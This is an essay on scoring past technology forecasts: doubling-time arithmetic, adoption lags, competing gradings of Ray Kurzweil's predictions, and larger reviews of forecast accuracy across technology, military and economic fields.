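# How accurate long-range technology predictions have been, and whether progress has a fixed doubling time

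## Dated predictions and doubling times

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines will be able to do, how well, and at what cost. Much of it consists of dated predictions, statements that a specific technology or level of performance will or will not exist by a certain date. Engineers, companies, governments and science writers have made them for generations. Many of the dates have passed, so anyone can compare the predictions with what happened.

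Dated predictions can be judged by how many came true on time and how early or late the others were. Many forecasters arrive at a date by assuming that a technology improves at a constant rate, with its performance doubling or its cost halving over a fixed period. The best-known example is Moore's law, which originally described the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. It therefore matters how constant these rates are. If a rate changes, every date that depends on it changes too, and a forecaster can be wrong by decades despite being right about what the technology would eventually do.

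### Whether, when, and how much

The prediction that people will one day live on Mars has no deadline, so years without a settlement can't refute it. Adding "by 2050" makes it testable. Adding "but not before 2050" also makes it testable, because the prediction is then wrong if settlers arrive earlier.

Many sensible remarks about the future have no dates in them. A well-known example, which appears in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, is the adage that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It comes from Roy Amara, a cofounder of the Institute for the Future. The adage may well be true, but it gives no length for either "run", so almost any history of early disappointment and later success will fit it.

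A prediction's lead time is the time between the day it was made and the predicted date. A prediction made in 1990 about 2010 has a lead time of twenty years. Lead time matters for judging errors because a technology arriving five years late is a serious miss for a prediction made five years ahead, but a rather good result for one made fifty years ahead.

Dated predictions also differ in what has to happen by the date. Some predict a milestone, such as the opening of a driverless taxi service, and others predict a level on a measured trend, such as the cost of a transistor. A judge needs only the measurement to check a predicted level, and can see that a forecast was, say, 20% too high. A milestone has either happened or not, and the verdict can depend entirely on how the prediction was worded. In a 2018 interview, Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney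 Brooks described a news story announcing that driverless cars had arrived in Tokyo. The car made four round trips a day on one fixed route, with a person in the driver's seat just in case. A judge going by the headline would mark "driverless taxis by 2018" as correct, but one who took it to mean a replacement for a taxi driver would mark it wrong.

### Demonstration, first service, wide adoption

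The Tokyo taxi is an example of a general problem. A technology "arrives" several times, first as a laboratory demonstration, then as a commercial product or service, and then through wide adoption. The common thread in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) is that people who see a proof of concept underestimate how long wide adoption will take.

How long are the gaps? Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, traced thirteen technologies through these stages. They generally started the clock at the first laboratory test of a prototype. They then noted the year the technology came on the market, and stopped the clock when the number in use (or, for power stations, the installed capacity) first reached 20% of its peak. The median time from start to finish was 32 years. Six of their cases show the spread:

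| Technology and market | Laboratory version | On the market | 20% of peak use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, worldwide | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Video cassette recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Cathode-ray television, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Grid-connected solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
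| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

Either stage, reaching the market or spreading after that, can take longer. The video recorder took 19 years to reach the shops and 8 more to get into homes, while the car took 23 years to reach the market and another 46 to pass the 20% mark. Products that replaced something people already owned tended to be faster (a median of 27 years) than products that had to create a market (35.5 years). The four ways of generating electricity were slowest, with a median of 43 years. These medians are rough because they come from only thirteen cases.

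Intuitive guesses are much shorter than these times. In University College Cork's *How long does energy innovation take*, some energy engineering students estimated that a new technology takes eight to ten years to reach 20% of its market. The shortest time in the table is 20 years.

The figures depend on definitions. Gross and colleagues found that household vehicles in the United States peaked at 258 million in 2014, so the threshold of 20% of the peak was about 52 million, which Americans passed in 1954. By any ordinary standard, the car was a mass product long before that, but growth in population and incomes kept raising the peak, and the 20% mark rose with it. For technologies that have not yet peaked, the 20% mark is still too low, so the time they took to reach it is underestimated. Gross and colleagues also chose only technologies that succeeded, so 32 years is an estimate of how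 long a new invention will take if it succeeds.

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 post, offers similar rules of thumb: ten to twenty years from a research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, twenty or more from a well-engineered product to deployment at scale, and over fifty years of deployment before a technology reshapes the economy. One of his examples is self-driving cars, which he follows from a 1987 talk about a car on a freeway near Munich to the robotaxis of 2026, still a tiny share of San Francisco's vehicles. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different".

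The data here are less one-sided than Brooks's view. Economists have estimated adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, which comes before wide use. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for fifteen technologies in 166 countries, and found shorter lags for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and estimated an average of 41 years. The lag fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones.

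That last comparison needs care because the only technologies in the sample with invention dates after 2000 are the third and fourth generations of mobile phone network, which were upgrades to a system that countries already had. Their average lags are seven years and two, and it is unclear how those numbers produce a 15. Fink and colleagues also start the clock for these networks at the first commercial launch, in Japan in 2001 and in Norway in 2009, but start it for solar power at the laboratory cell of 1954. The networks' lags therefore leave out the time from laboratory to market, which took decades for solar power. The data also stop in 2023, so a network launched in 2009 could not have shown a lag longer than fourteen years. But even among technologies invented before 1990, the lag falls by about 0.9% for each later year of invention, so lags probably are getting shorter, though slowly.

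### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that grows by the same percentage in every period doubles at regular intervals. The length of that interval is its doubling time, D. If the quantity stands at N0 today, then after a time t it stands at

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/D)

When t equals D, the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled; when t equals 3D, it has grown eightfold. For a falling cost, the same formula works with a minus sign in the exponent, and D is the time the cost takes to halve.

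Growth rates convert into doubling times. With a continuous growth rate g,

D = ln 2 / g

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. People more often quote growth per year, and an annual rate r corresponds to g = ln(1 + r). Growth of 25% a year gives g = 0.223 and a doubling time of 3.1 years. The adoption lags above, falling at 0.9% per year of invention, halve about every 75 years.

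A doubling time can also come straight from two measurements. Count the doublings between them and divide the elapsed time by that count. A measure that rises from 50 to 400 in six years has doubled three times, so D is two years. The count of doublings is the logarithm to base 2 of the ratio, written log2, and the same logarithm gives the formula that matters most for forecasting:

time to reach a target = D × log2(target / present level)

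Suppose a task needs computers a thousand times better than today's on some agreed measure. That takes about ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. The computers would arrive in about ten years if the doubling time is one year, and in about twenty if it is two.

A dated prediction implies a doubling time, equal to the lead time divided by the number of doublings required, even if the forecaster never mentions a rate of progress. If a forecaster in 2026 predicts that computers will be able to do a task in 2036, and the task requires a thousandfold improvement, the forecaster has assumed about ten doublings in ten years, or one a year. Two people who agree about the technology and what the task requires can still give dates ten years apart because one assumes a doubling time of one year and the other assumes two.

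Over long lead times, a modest error in the assumed doubling time can shift a predicted date more than a large error in the amount of improvement required. Suppose a forecaster expects a task to need a thousandfold improvement, which takes about ten years at one doubling a year. If the task actually needs a ten-thousandfold improvement, that adds 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years, whereas a doubling time of two years instead of one would add ten years.

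The doubling time can also change. Growth is exponential if the doubling time is constant, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling in the thousandfold task takes one year and the doubling time stays constant, the ten doublings take ten years. They take about six and a half years if each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, and about sixteen if each is 10% longer. In the first year or two, the three cases would be hard to tell apart.

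A forecaster who predicts a milestone from a trend assumes both that the measure will reach a certain level by a given date and that the milestone will follow once it does. Computers may become a thousand times better by that measure on schedule and still fail at the task because it requires something the measure doesn't capture. A judge who scores the two forecasts together will then learn little about either, because only the forecast of the level was right.

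### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Forecasters usually draw such trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal amounts. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and every doubling covers the same distance. An exponential trend, which on an ordinary scale looks almost flat before rising steeply, becomes a straight line. The steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time D. A superexponential trend bends upwards, and a slowing one bends towards the horizontal.

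A logarithmic scale fits a century of progress on one page, but it also makes errors look small. On a chart 20 centimetres tall that covers a millionfold improvement, a point that misses the line by a factor of two is only one centimetre away from it. That error equals a full doubling time, which may be several years for a slow technology.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart means that the percentage growth was about the same each year over the period measured. The line is easy to extend past the last measurement, and the extension looks like a continuation of the data, but the chart doesn't show why growth was steady or whether the causes will persist.

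A trend that fits early data well can still give a wrong forecast, as the spread of new products shows. The share of people or firms that have adopted a product often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and then flattening as the market fills up. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve, which Fink and colleagues trace to a 1957 study of hybrid corn in the American Midwest. A logistic curve is almost exactly exponential at first. When adoption reaches 10% of its eventual ceiling, the curve is only 10% below the pure exponential, a gap that ordinary noise in the data could hide. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high as the logistic curve. A forecaster with data from only the early years cannot tell from it which curve adoption is following.

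New energy sources have followed this pattern. Gross and colleagues cite work by Kramer and Haigh, who found that these sources grew by about 25% a year in their early decades, then switched from exponential to linear growth when they reached roughly 1% of the world's energy supply. Growth of 25% a year means doubling every 3.1 years, so a source with 1% of a constant world supply would reach 10% in a little over ten years. If it instead kept adding a quarter of a percentage point each year, as it did at the switch, it would take 36 years. Growth before the switch is the same in both cases.

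Growth in market share must eventually slow because a share cannot exceed 100%, but transistor cost and computer speed have no such obvious limit. A forecaster who extends either of those trends assumes that its causes will last. The trend alone cannot support that assumption, so the forecaster needs other evidence, including whether earlier forecasts came true by their predicted dates.

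## How old predictions are scored: the case of Ray Kurzweil

Scoring old forecasts is harder than counting which ones came true on time. Ray Kurzweil put his own success rate at 86%, while an outside reviewer put it at 7%. Kurzweil is an American inventor who worked on text scanning and speech recognition before his books about the future made him famous. Most arguments about his record concern *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Many of its dates rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that information technologies improve exponentially.

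In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His 86% accuracy figure counts the first two groups as correct.

Other graders were harsher. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI forecasts, recruited volunteers to grade the same book. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports how two groups graded the predictions for 2009. One group worked through Youtopia, a site that awarded points for good deeds. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (Armstrong, 2020) covers those for 2019. Dan Luu, a blogger who graded Kurzweil in a wider review of futurists, gave him a score of 7%.

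| Graders | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong | In between or undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's own volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% | 10% |
| Luu | A Wikipedia list | 7% | – | – |

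### Choosing the predictions

People remember striking successes and embarrassing failures, so a reviewer who works from memory will usually confirm the opinion he started with. John Rennie (2010), in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, observed that praise for Kurzweil often begins with his 1990 forecast of an internet for the general public. Critics also choose their examples selectively. Kurzweil complained that one had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out most of the 127 he counted as right. His complaint was fair, because eight predictions picked by someone who already knows the outcomes don't show how often the rest came true.

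A reviewer can avoid this selection bias by grading every prediction in a source or by drawing a random sample before checking any outcomes. Armstrong did both. He first graded ten random predictions himself and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. Then he gave volunteers the full list to grade.

Even a full list depends on what the reviewer counts as a prediction. Rennie cites Kurzweil's suggestion that a new class of drugs that block the growth of blood vessels in tumours would help to reduce cancer. Elsewhere in the book, a fictional interviewer from the future tells Kurzweil that this was an understatement, because bio-engineered treatments had ended most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil replies that he wasn't willing to predict that. A reviewer who counts the interviewer's line as a prediction would record a bad miss, even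 though Kurzweil declined to make that claim.

Luu's 7% comes from a different list of predictions than the other scores. Luu graded a Wikipedia page of Kurzweil's predictions as it stood when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis published an article that linked to it and repeated the 86% figure. Wikipedia's editors probably preferred bold claims to routine ones, and bold claims fail more often. The 7% therefore doesn't show that 93% of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were wrong.

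### Splitting passages into single claims

Counts of the book's predictions for 2009 vary. Rennie reports that early in 2010 Kurzweil told a critic he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total. By October he was counting 147 from the same book and scored himself at 86%. Armstrong divided the 2009 material into 172 statements.

Splitting a prediction into parts can inflate its score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. In the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, one of the graders said he had marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives a score of one out of two. A reviewer who treated the passage as a single prediction about intelligent roads would have recorded a miss. The statement about local roads only limits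 the main claim, and hardly anyone in 1999 would have doubted it.

Splitting a prediction into several claims can also lower a score, when one mistake makes several of them false. Five of the 105 statements about 2019 were judged false by everyone who graded them, and all five describe lifelike virtual contact between people who are apart. Kurzweil's mistake about one technology therefore counted against him five times, though a correct prediction would also have counted several times in his favor.

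Grading passages whole also has a drawback, because a long prediction has more ways to fail. One reader regraded a sample that Armstrong had graded himself and gave Kurzweil 10–20%, while Armstrong had given him more than 50%. The reader thought most of the gap arose because Armstrong allowed "weakly true" if most of a prediction was sound, while the reader required every part to be basically right. The reader added that grading each sentence separately would raise Kurzweil's score.

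### Fixing what counts as true

A reviewer should settle a prediction's deadline, the place it applies to and the meaning of its words before looking at outcomes. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013) describes Armstrong's method, including his instructions to graders. He told them to judge conditions in the United States unless a prediction named somewhere else, and to accept anything that had come true by 2011. He allowed two years beyond the 2009 deadline because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of his ideas into a ten-year format.

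Extra time helps a forecaster who tends to predict technologies too early, since few technologies disappear once people have them. The 2019 predictions got no extra time, because Armstrong asked the volunteers grading them to judge the world as it was in 2019. At least two things could explain why the share graded right fell from 42% for 2009 to 24% for 2019. Twenty-year predictions are harder than ten-year ones, and the 2019 predictions were held to a stricter deadline.

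Graders need to take the same care with a prediction's wording because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it has happened. They can grade vague predictions too generously, because someone who knows what happened can usually find a reading that fits, and specific, correct ones too harshly, because they now look obvious. Armstrong told his graders to ask whether a person in 1999 could have profited from believing the prediction, to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, and not to mark down a prediction for seeming trivial.

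It also helps to check whether the chosen reading was already true when the prediction was made. In 2005, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010 into clothing and the environment. A generous reader could say he was right because smartphones and tablets took over much of the desktop computer's work. But Rennie pointed out that such phones and pocket computers were already popular in 2005, so on that reading Kurzweil was describing the present and deserves no credit for foresight.

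### Choosing the graders

Forecasters who grade their own predictions know what they meant, but they also want to be right and can remember a meaning that suits the outcome. Outsiders don't share that motive, but they may dislike the forecaster or not know that a predicted product exists. A fair review uses several graders who work separately and reports how far they disagree.

Eighteen people volunteered through the forum LessWrong and a Reddit group on futurology to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and nine of them did. Armstrong gave each a list of the 172 statements in a different random order. Some people stopped after ten statements and one graded all 172, so if everyone had started at the top of the same list, the later statements would have had hardly any grades. The nine produced 531 grades, about three per statement, on a five-point scale from "true" to "false" with "cannot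 decide" in the middle. The totals hardly changed when Armstrong weighted each person equally instead of each grade.

The Youtopia volunteers were harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. They graded all but one of the same statements, so a different set of statements can't explain their harsher grades. But they chose which statements to grade, and Armstrong did not tell them to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, as he had the other group. They also produced only 204 grades for 171 statements, so most statements had only one grader. The twelve-point gap between the groups could come from the people, the instructions or chance, and it is a reasonable guide to how uncertain either figure is.

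The 2019 exercise was much larger. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those graded all 105 statements. The 34 volunteers gave 3,078 grades in total, an average of about 29 per statement. The news site Slashdot reported the breakdown as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecidable, 15% weakly false and 52% false (the total is 101% because of rounding).

Using more graders reduces the effect of one person's odd judgement, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share. If most volunteers had never heard of some specialised device, using thirty of them instead of three would not fix the error. Kurzweil could reasonably object on those grounds, and a review could respond by showing the graders his evidence for each claim and letting them revise their marks.

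### Vague and nearly right claims

Many predictions fall between clear success and clear failure, and how these are counted can decide the result. In the 2019 exercise, Kurzweil scores 12% if only "true" counts as right, 24% if "weakly true" also counts, and 34% if undecidable statements do too. Kurzweil gave his own predictions for 2009 a score of 86%, which drops to 78% without those he labelled "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a year or two. His scale had no matching label for claims that were only technically true, so borderline predictions could be graded up but not down.

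One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 can be graded right or wrong depending on how strictly it is read. He wrote that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Kurzweil marked this correct, which it is under his lenient rule of counting any device with a processor that serves an individual. He cited music players worn on sleeves, computers in hearing aids, and jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. A strict grader would ask what a reader in 1999 took "personal computer" and "embedded" to mean. A phone in a pocket is not part of the jacket, and very few people in 2009 wore a ring or an earring with a computer inside. Under that reading, the first half of the prediction is true and the second half is false, so a grader who requires both must mark it wrong.

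The other prediction was that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech from one language to another. Kurzweil granted that nobody could buy a translating telephone as of June 2009, but pointed to apps on sale by the end of the year, including a Spanish–English translator released for the iPhone in October. Two graders could agree on every fact about these apps and still score the prediction differently. A lenient grader could accept it as essentially correct because the product existed and more were on the way, while a strict grader would mark it false because an app that has been on sale for two months is not yet in common use. Kurzweil had predicted wide adoption but claimed credit when the first commercial product appeared, and wide adoption often comes many years later.

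Kurzweil's defence of the claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use by 2009 has the same weakness. His review quotes a forecast that one type, which connects its layers with vertical wiring, would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

Some statements are too vague to score under any rule. The 2019 graders disagreed most over whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". More than 46% of them chose "cannot decide" for the statement that people now fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions. Scientists had known this long before 1999, so it was hardly a prediction. Forecasters can avoid being marked wrong by being vague, so a reviewer who drops vague statements should say how many there were.

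### Were the misses merely late?

Kurzweil mainly defends his predictions by saying that they were often only a few years early, and that the book specified decades, not exact years. He illustrates this with a bet against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges cannot tell it from a person in conversation. If no computer passes until 2033, Kurzweil accepts that he would lose the money, but says that his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", because his critics expect the feat to take centuries or never to happen.

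That is a fair answer to people who said "never", but it doesn't make the predicted date correct. Kurzweil himself says that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. A company that planned for speech translation to be common in 2009 could have gone bankrupt despite having the right idea.

The defence can be tested. If Kurzweil was ten years too early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expected, they should be true by 2039. Armstrong suggested grading them again in both years. He also noted that many of the predictions are likely to stay true once they become true, so the score should rise with time even if neither theory is right. A higher score in 2029 will therefore be weak evidence on its own.

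Some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 have come true. *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, a forum post that quotes the book, includes the claim that people would be starting to have relationships with automated companions, teachers and lovers. This describes ordinary chatbot use in 2026, and Replika, a companion app, has claimed two million active users. In the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, a reader wrote in 2020 that translation apps for ordinary conversation and glasses that caption speech in real time had become real only in the past few years, so those predictions were roughly on time.

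The five statements that every grader marked false are still false in 2026. People do not routinely see three-dimensional images during phone calls, and nobody mistakes a projected caller for someone in the room. No fully convincing artificial sense of touch is widely available, so remote touch has not become popular for medical examinations or sex, and people do not often prefer remote sex to sex with a partner who is nearby. Headsets exist, but demand for them has been slow to grow. According to the blog post *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*, sales forecasts for Apple's Vision Pro fell from one million to 150,000. Kurzweil also expected carbon nanotube circuits to be common and hard disks to be gone, but chips are still made of silicon and data centres still buy hard disks.

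Computing power allows a more exact test, because a shortfall can be converted into doublings and then into years. Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations a second, by 2009. In 2010 he wrote that Sequoia, a planned IBM machine of that speed, would be nearly eight times as fast as the record holder at the time, a gap of about three doublings. Sequoia began running in 2012, so it is fair to describe the prediction as three years late.

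Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain. The blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared his figure with a desktop computer that cost over $10,000 and found the desktop about 1,000 times too slow. Closing that gap would take about ten doublings, or ten to twenty years at a doubling time of one to two years, without accounting for the desktop's higher price. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the delay grew from three years on a ten-year prediction to at least ten on a twenty-year one.

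Some of the misses were predictions that came true late, and the length of the delay varied. The reader who wrote in 2020 thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology. No single correction, such as adding ten years to every date, would make the 2019 list accurate.

One prediction came true late and then stopped being true. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings in 2019 to take place at a distance. Much of both moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic, and most pupils later went back to their classrooms. A grader who gave him credit for being only a year late would be crediting him for an effect of the pandemic.

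### Allowing for difficulty

A hit rate counts every correct prediction equally. The 2019 graders gave their best average mark to the prediction that "the existence of the human underclass continues as an issue", and their next best to the prediction that privacy would remain a major political and social problem. Both were right, but a forecaster can raise a hit rate almost at will by adding safe predictions like these.

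Predictions can also be less original than they look, as Rennie says of Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of a society that used computer networks for everyday tasks. France had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel service since 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers, send messages and buy train tickets. Kurzweil was right that such services would spread, but some were already in use in France when he made the forecast.

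A forecaster who is right less than half the time can still do better than chance. Guessing is right half the time only when there are two equally likely answers. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that students would own computers weighing less than a pound and use them mainly by voice and stylus. Classrooms could have developed in many other ways, so a guess that specific would usually be wrong. If 5% of such claims come true by luck, a guesser would get about 5 right out of 100, and someone who got 30 right would have done six times better.

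A simple formula adjusts for this. If h is the share of predictions that came true and b is the share that would have come true by guessing, then

skill = (h − b) / (1 − b)

Skill is 1 for a perfect record and 0 for one no better than guessing. If a forecaster gets 30% of predictions right (h) and guessing would get 5% right (b), skill is about 0.26. A forecaster who gets 80% right on a list where guessing also gets 80% has a skill of 0. Even Luu's 7% would be better than guessing if the claims on the Wikipedia list each had only a 1% chance of coming true.

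Nobody has measured how often Kurzweil's predictions would have come true by chance. Armstrong concluded that even a 30% success rate was much better than chance, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found the predictions surprisingly good and Kurzweil's own assessment of them very inaccurate. The finding about his self-assessment is much firmer than the finding that the predictions were good. When a reader asked how to calculate the chance rate, the only answer in the discussion was a subjective impression that the predictions were quite specific. Overlap between the predictions weakens the case further, because a forecaster who is lucky about one trend may get a dozen predictions right as a result.

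A better baseline would be other people's answers to the same questions in 1999. Even that would be a little unfair to Kurzweil, since judging an idea is easier than having it. One reader remembered that in high school he had marked in the book's margins whether he agreed with each prediction, and he offered to look for his copy.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Ranking forecasters by hit rates from separate lists is also misleading, because the lists can differ in difficulty. If a forecaster gets 90% of easy predictions right and 10% of hard ones, she scores 74% on a list of 80 easy predictions and 20 hard ones, but 26% on a list of 20 easy and 80 hard, under the same grading rule.

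The gap between Luu's 7% and Kurzweil's 86% also can't measure how much Kurzweil overrated himself, because the two figures come from different lists of predictions. Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42% and 30% make a fairer comparison, since all three cover the 2009 predictions in one book. Most of the difference between them must come from how the graders split the passages and what they accepted as true. A reviewer could compare Kurzweil with another forecaster only if both had answered the same questions at about the same time and were graded by the same rules.

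## What the larger reviews of past forecasts found

Kurzweil is one forecaster with one theory of progress, so we can't judge the accuracy of long-range predictions in general from his record. Other reviewers have graded larger or more varied collections, with results ranging from 3% right for one popular science writer to 76% for a set of military forecasts. Much of that spread comes from which predictions they graded and what they counted as a success.

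In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published a famous list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of technologists and futurists graded that list. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) graded about 300 forecasts in a project for the US Department of Defense. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied a similar method to forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including many about population and the economy. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the 2018 study to learn how far it could trust such forecasts, and chose the source documents.

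*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checks 1990s predictions of what armies would have by 2020. *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports how the consultancy Arb Research graded the nonfiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Luu, the blogger who graded Kurzweil, also reviewed the predictions of ten others, most of whom came from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists.

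| Review | Predictions | Years ahead | Graders | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from one book | 33 | Panel of eight | A good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, all on technology | Up to 20 | Analysts at a research firm | Arrival within 30% of the lead time | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, of which 128 on technology | 10 or more | Analysts at the same firm | The same 30% rule | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
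| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | 20–30 | Ten US Army scientists | A working system anywhere by 2020 | 76% (average mark) |
| Leech | 458 by three writers | 30 or more | Arb's staff and contractors | Had come true, leaving out ambiguous cases | Asimov 44%, Clarke 47%, Heinlein 32% |
| Luu | Books, lists and interviews | Mixed | Luu | Luu's own reading | Kurzweil 7%, Kaku 3%, Dixon 10% |

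### What counted as a success

Albright's eight judges independently graded the forecasts on a five-point scale. The top two grades meant that a prediction had come true, the middle one that it might still happen, and the bottom two that it was wrong. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that a forecast passed if its average mark fell within the top two grades, and about 45 of the 100 did. The judges gave their best marks to cheap high-capacity communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defences against ballistic missiles. They disagreed most about loosely worded entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

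Fye and Mullins used a stricter rule, under which the predicted date could be off by no more than 30% of the lead time. A prediction made in 1990 for 2000 passed only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, so a prediction also failed if the technology arrived too early.

Kott and Perconti were much more lenient. They marked a statement fully true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use even experimentally. They didn't require wide adoption, and a technology counted no matter how early it arrived. They chose this standard because armies often don't buy a new weapon until a war requires it, and they wanted to judge the technology separately from the politics. Assessors could also give partial marks. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti decided the mark themselves, giving extra weight to those who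 knew the field best.

Their 76% is therefore mostly a count of technologies that exist, and is no evidence that military forecasters were five times better than the long-range forecasters whom Fye and colleagues scored at 14%. The list even includes predictions that cannot both be right. One source, a novel, put an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, and another said that no ground or air platform would have electromagnetic guns.

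Kott and Perconti also give a higher figure, 89%, for statements that pointed to a field where researchers had made real advances and were still investing. That figure may be useful to someone who allocates research money, but it is little evidence that forecasters got the dates right, because a prediction can pass this test even if the predicted system still doesn't exist.

### Information was easier to predict than machinery

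In three of the reviews, forecasts about computing and communication were more accurate than the rest. Albright sorted the 100 innovations into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but they could not explain the difference from their data.

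Kott and Perconti found a similar gap. Their 38 statements about gathering, processing and disrupting information received an average mark of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for 43 statements about weapons, protection and vehicles. Statements about sensors averaged 0.95, and those about weapons aimed at visible targets averaged 0.50. Chance would not easily explain the difference between the two groups. If a mark of 0.5 or more counts as a pass, 36 of the 38 information statements passed, but only 30 of the 43 physical ones did.

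Albright suggested that by 1967 computers had been improving and getting cheaper steadily for long enough that a forecaster could extend the trend. Kott and Perconti thought the reasons were far from obvious, and that the maturity of the technologies might matter too. Albright's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Kurzweil based his 2019 predictions on the same kind of trend and most of them were wrong. A steady fall in the cost of computing makes it fairly safe to predict that businesses will use computers everywhere, but it is much less help in predicting when people will wear them as jewellery.

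Mullins found that, outside technology, forecasts of population were right most often (41%) and forecasts of the economy least often (18%). Forecasts of natural resources (40%), energy (31%) and the environment (30%) fell in between. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did poorly in most fields, so the method may explain part of their low score.

### Do predictions get worse with distance?

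Fye and colleagues found that forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, compared with 14% for longer ones. But Mullins found no decline within the long range. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% at more than 20.

The 30% rule partly explains this, because it allows a larger error as the lead time grows. A ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine. Equal success rates therefore mean that the thirty-year forecasts missed by about three times as many years. Their errors were no larger in proportion to the lead time, but they are still less useful to someone who has to plan for a particular year.

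The rule doesn't explain why long forecasts scored 14% in one study and about 35% in the other. The mixture of subjects doesn't explain it either, since Mullins's technology forecasts alone scored 37%. The choice of documents probably matters more. Two NASA reports from the 1970s supplied 65 of Mullins's forecasts, and 34 of those were right. NASA had some control over the outcomes it was predicting. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives an example from the sample, a 1975 forecast of how fast a system of relay satellites would carry data by 2000. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had no such control over the outcomes in its 1964 study, which scored 16%.

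### Are predicted dates always too early?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. The 236 events with an arrival date in Mullins's study arrived on average about one year before the predicted date, but forecasts typically missed by five to ten years in either direction.

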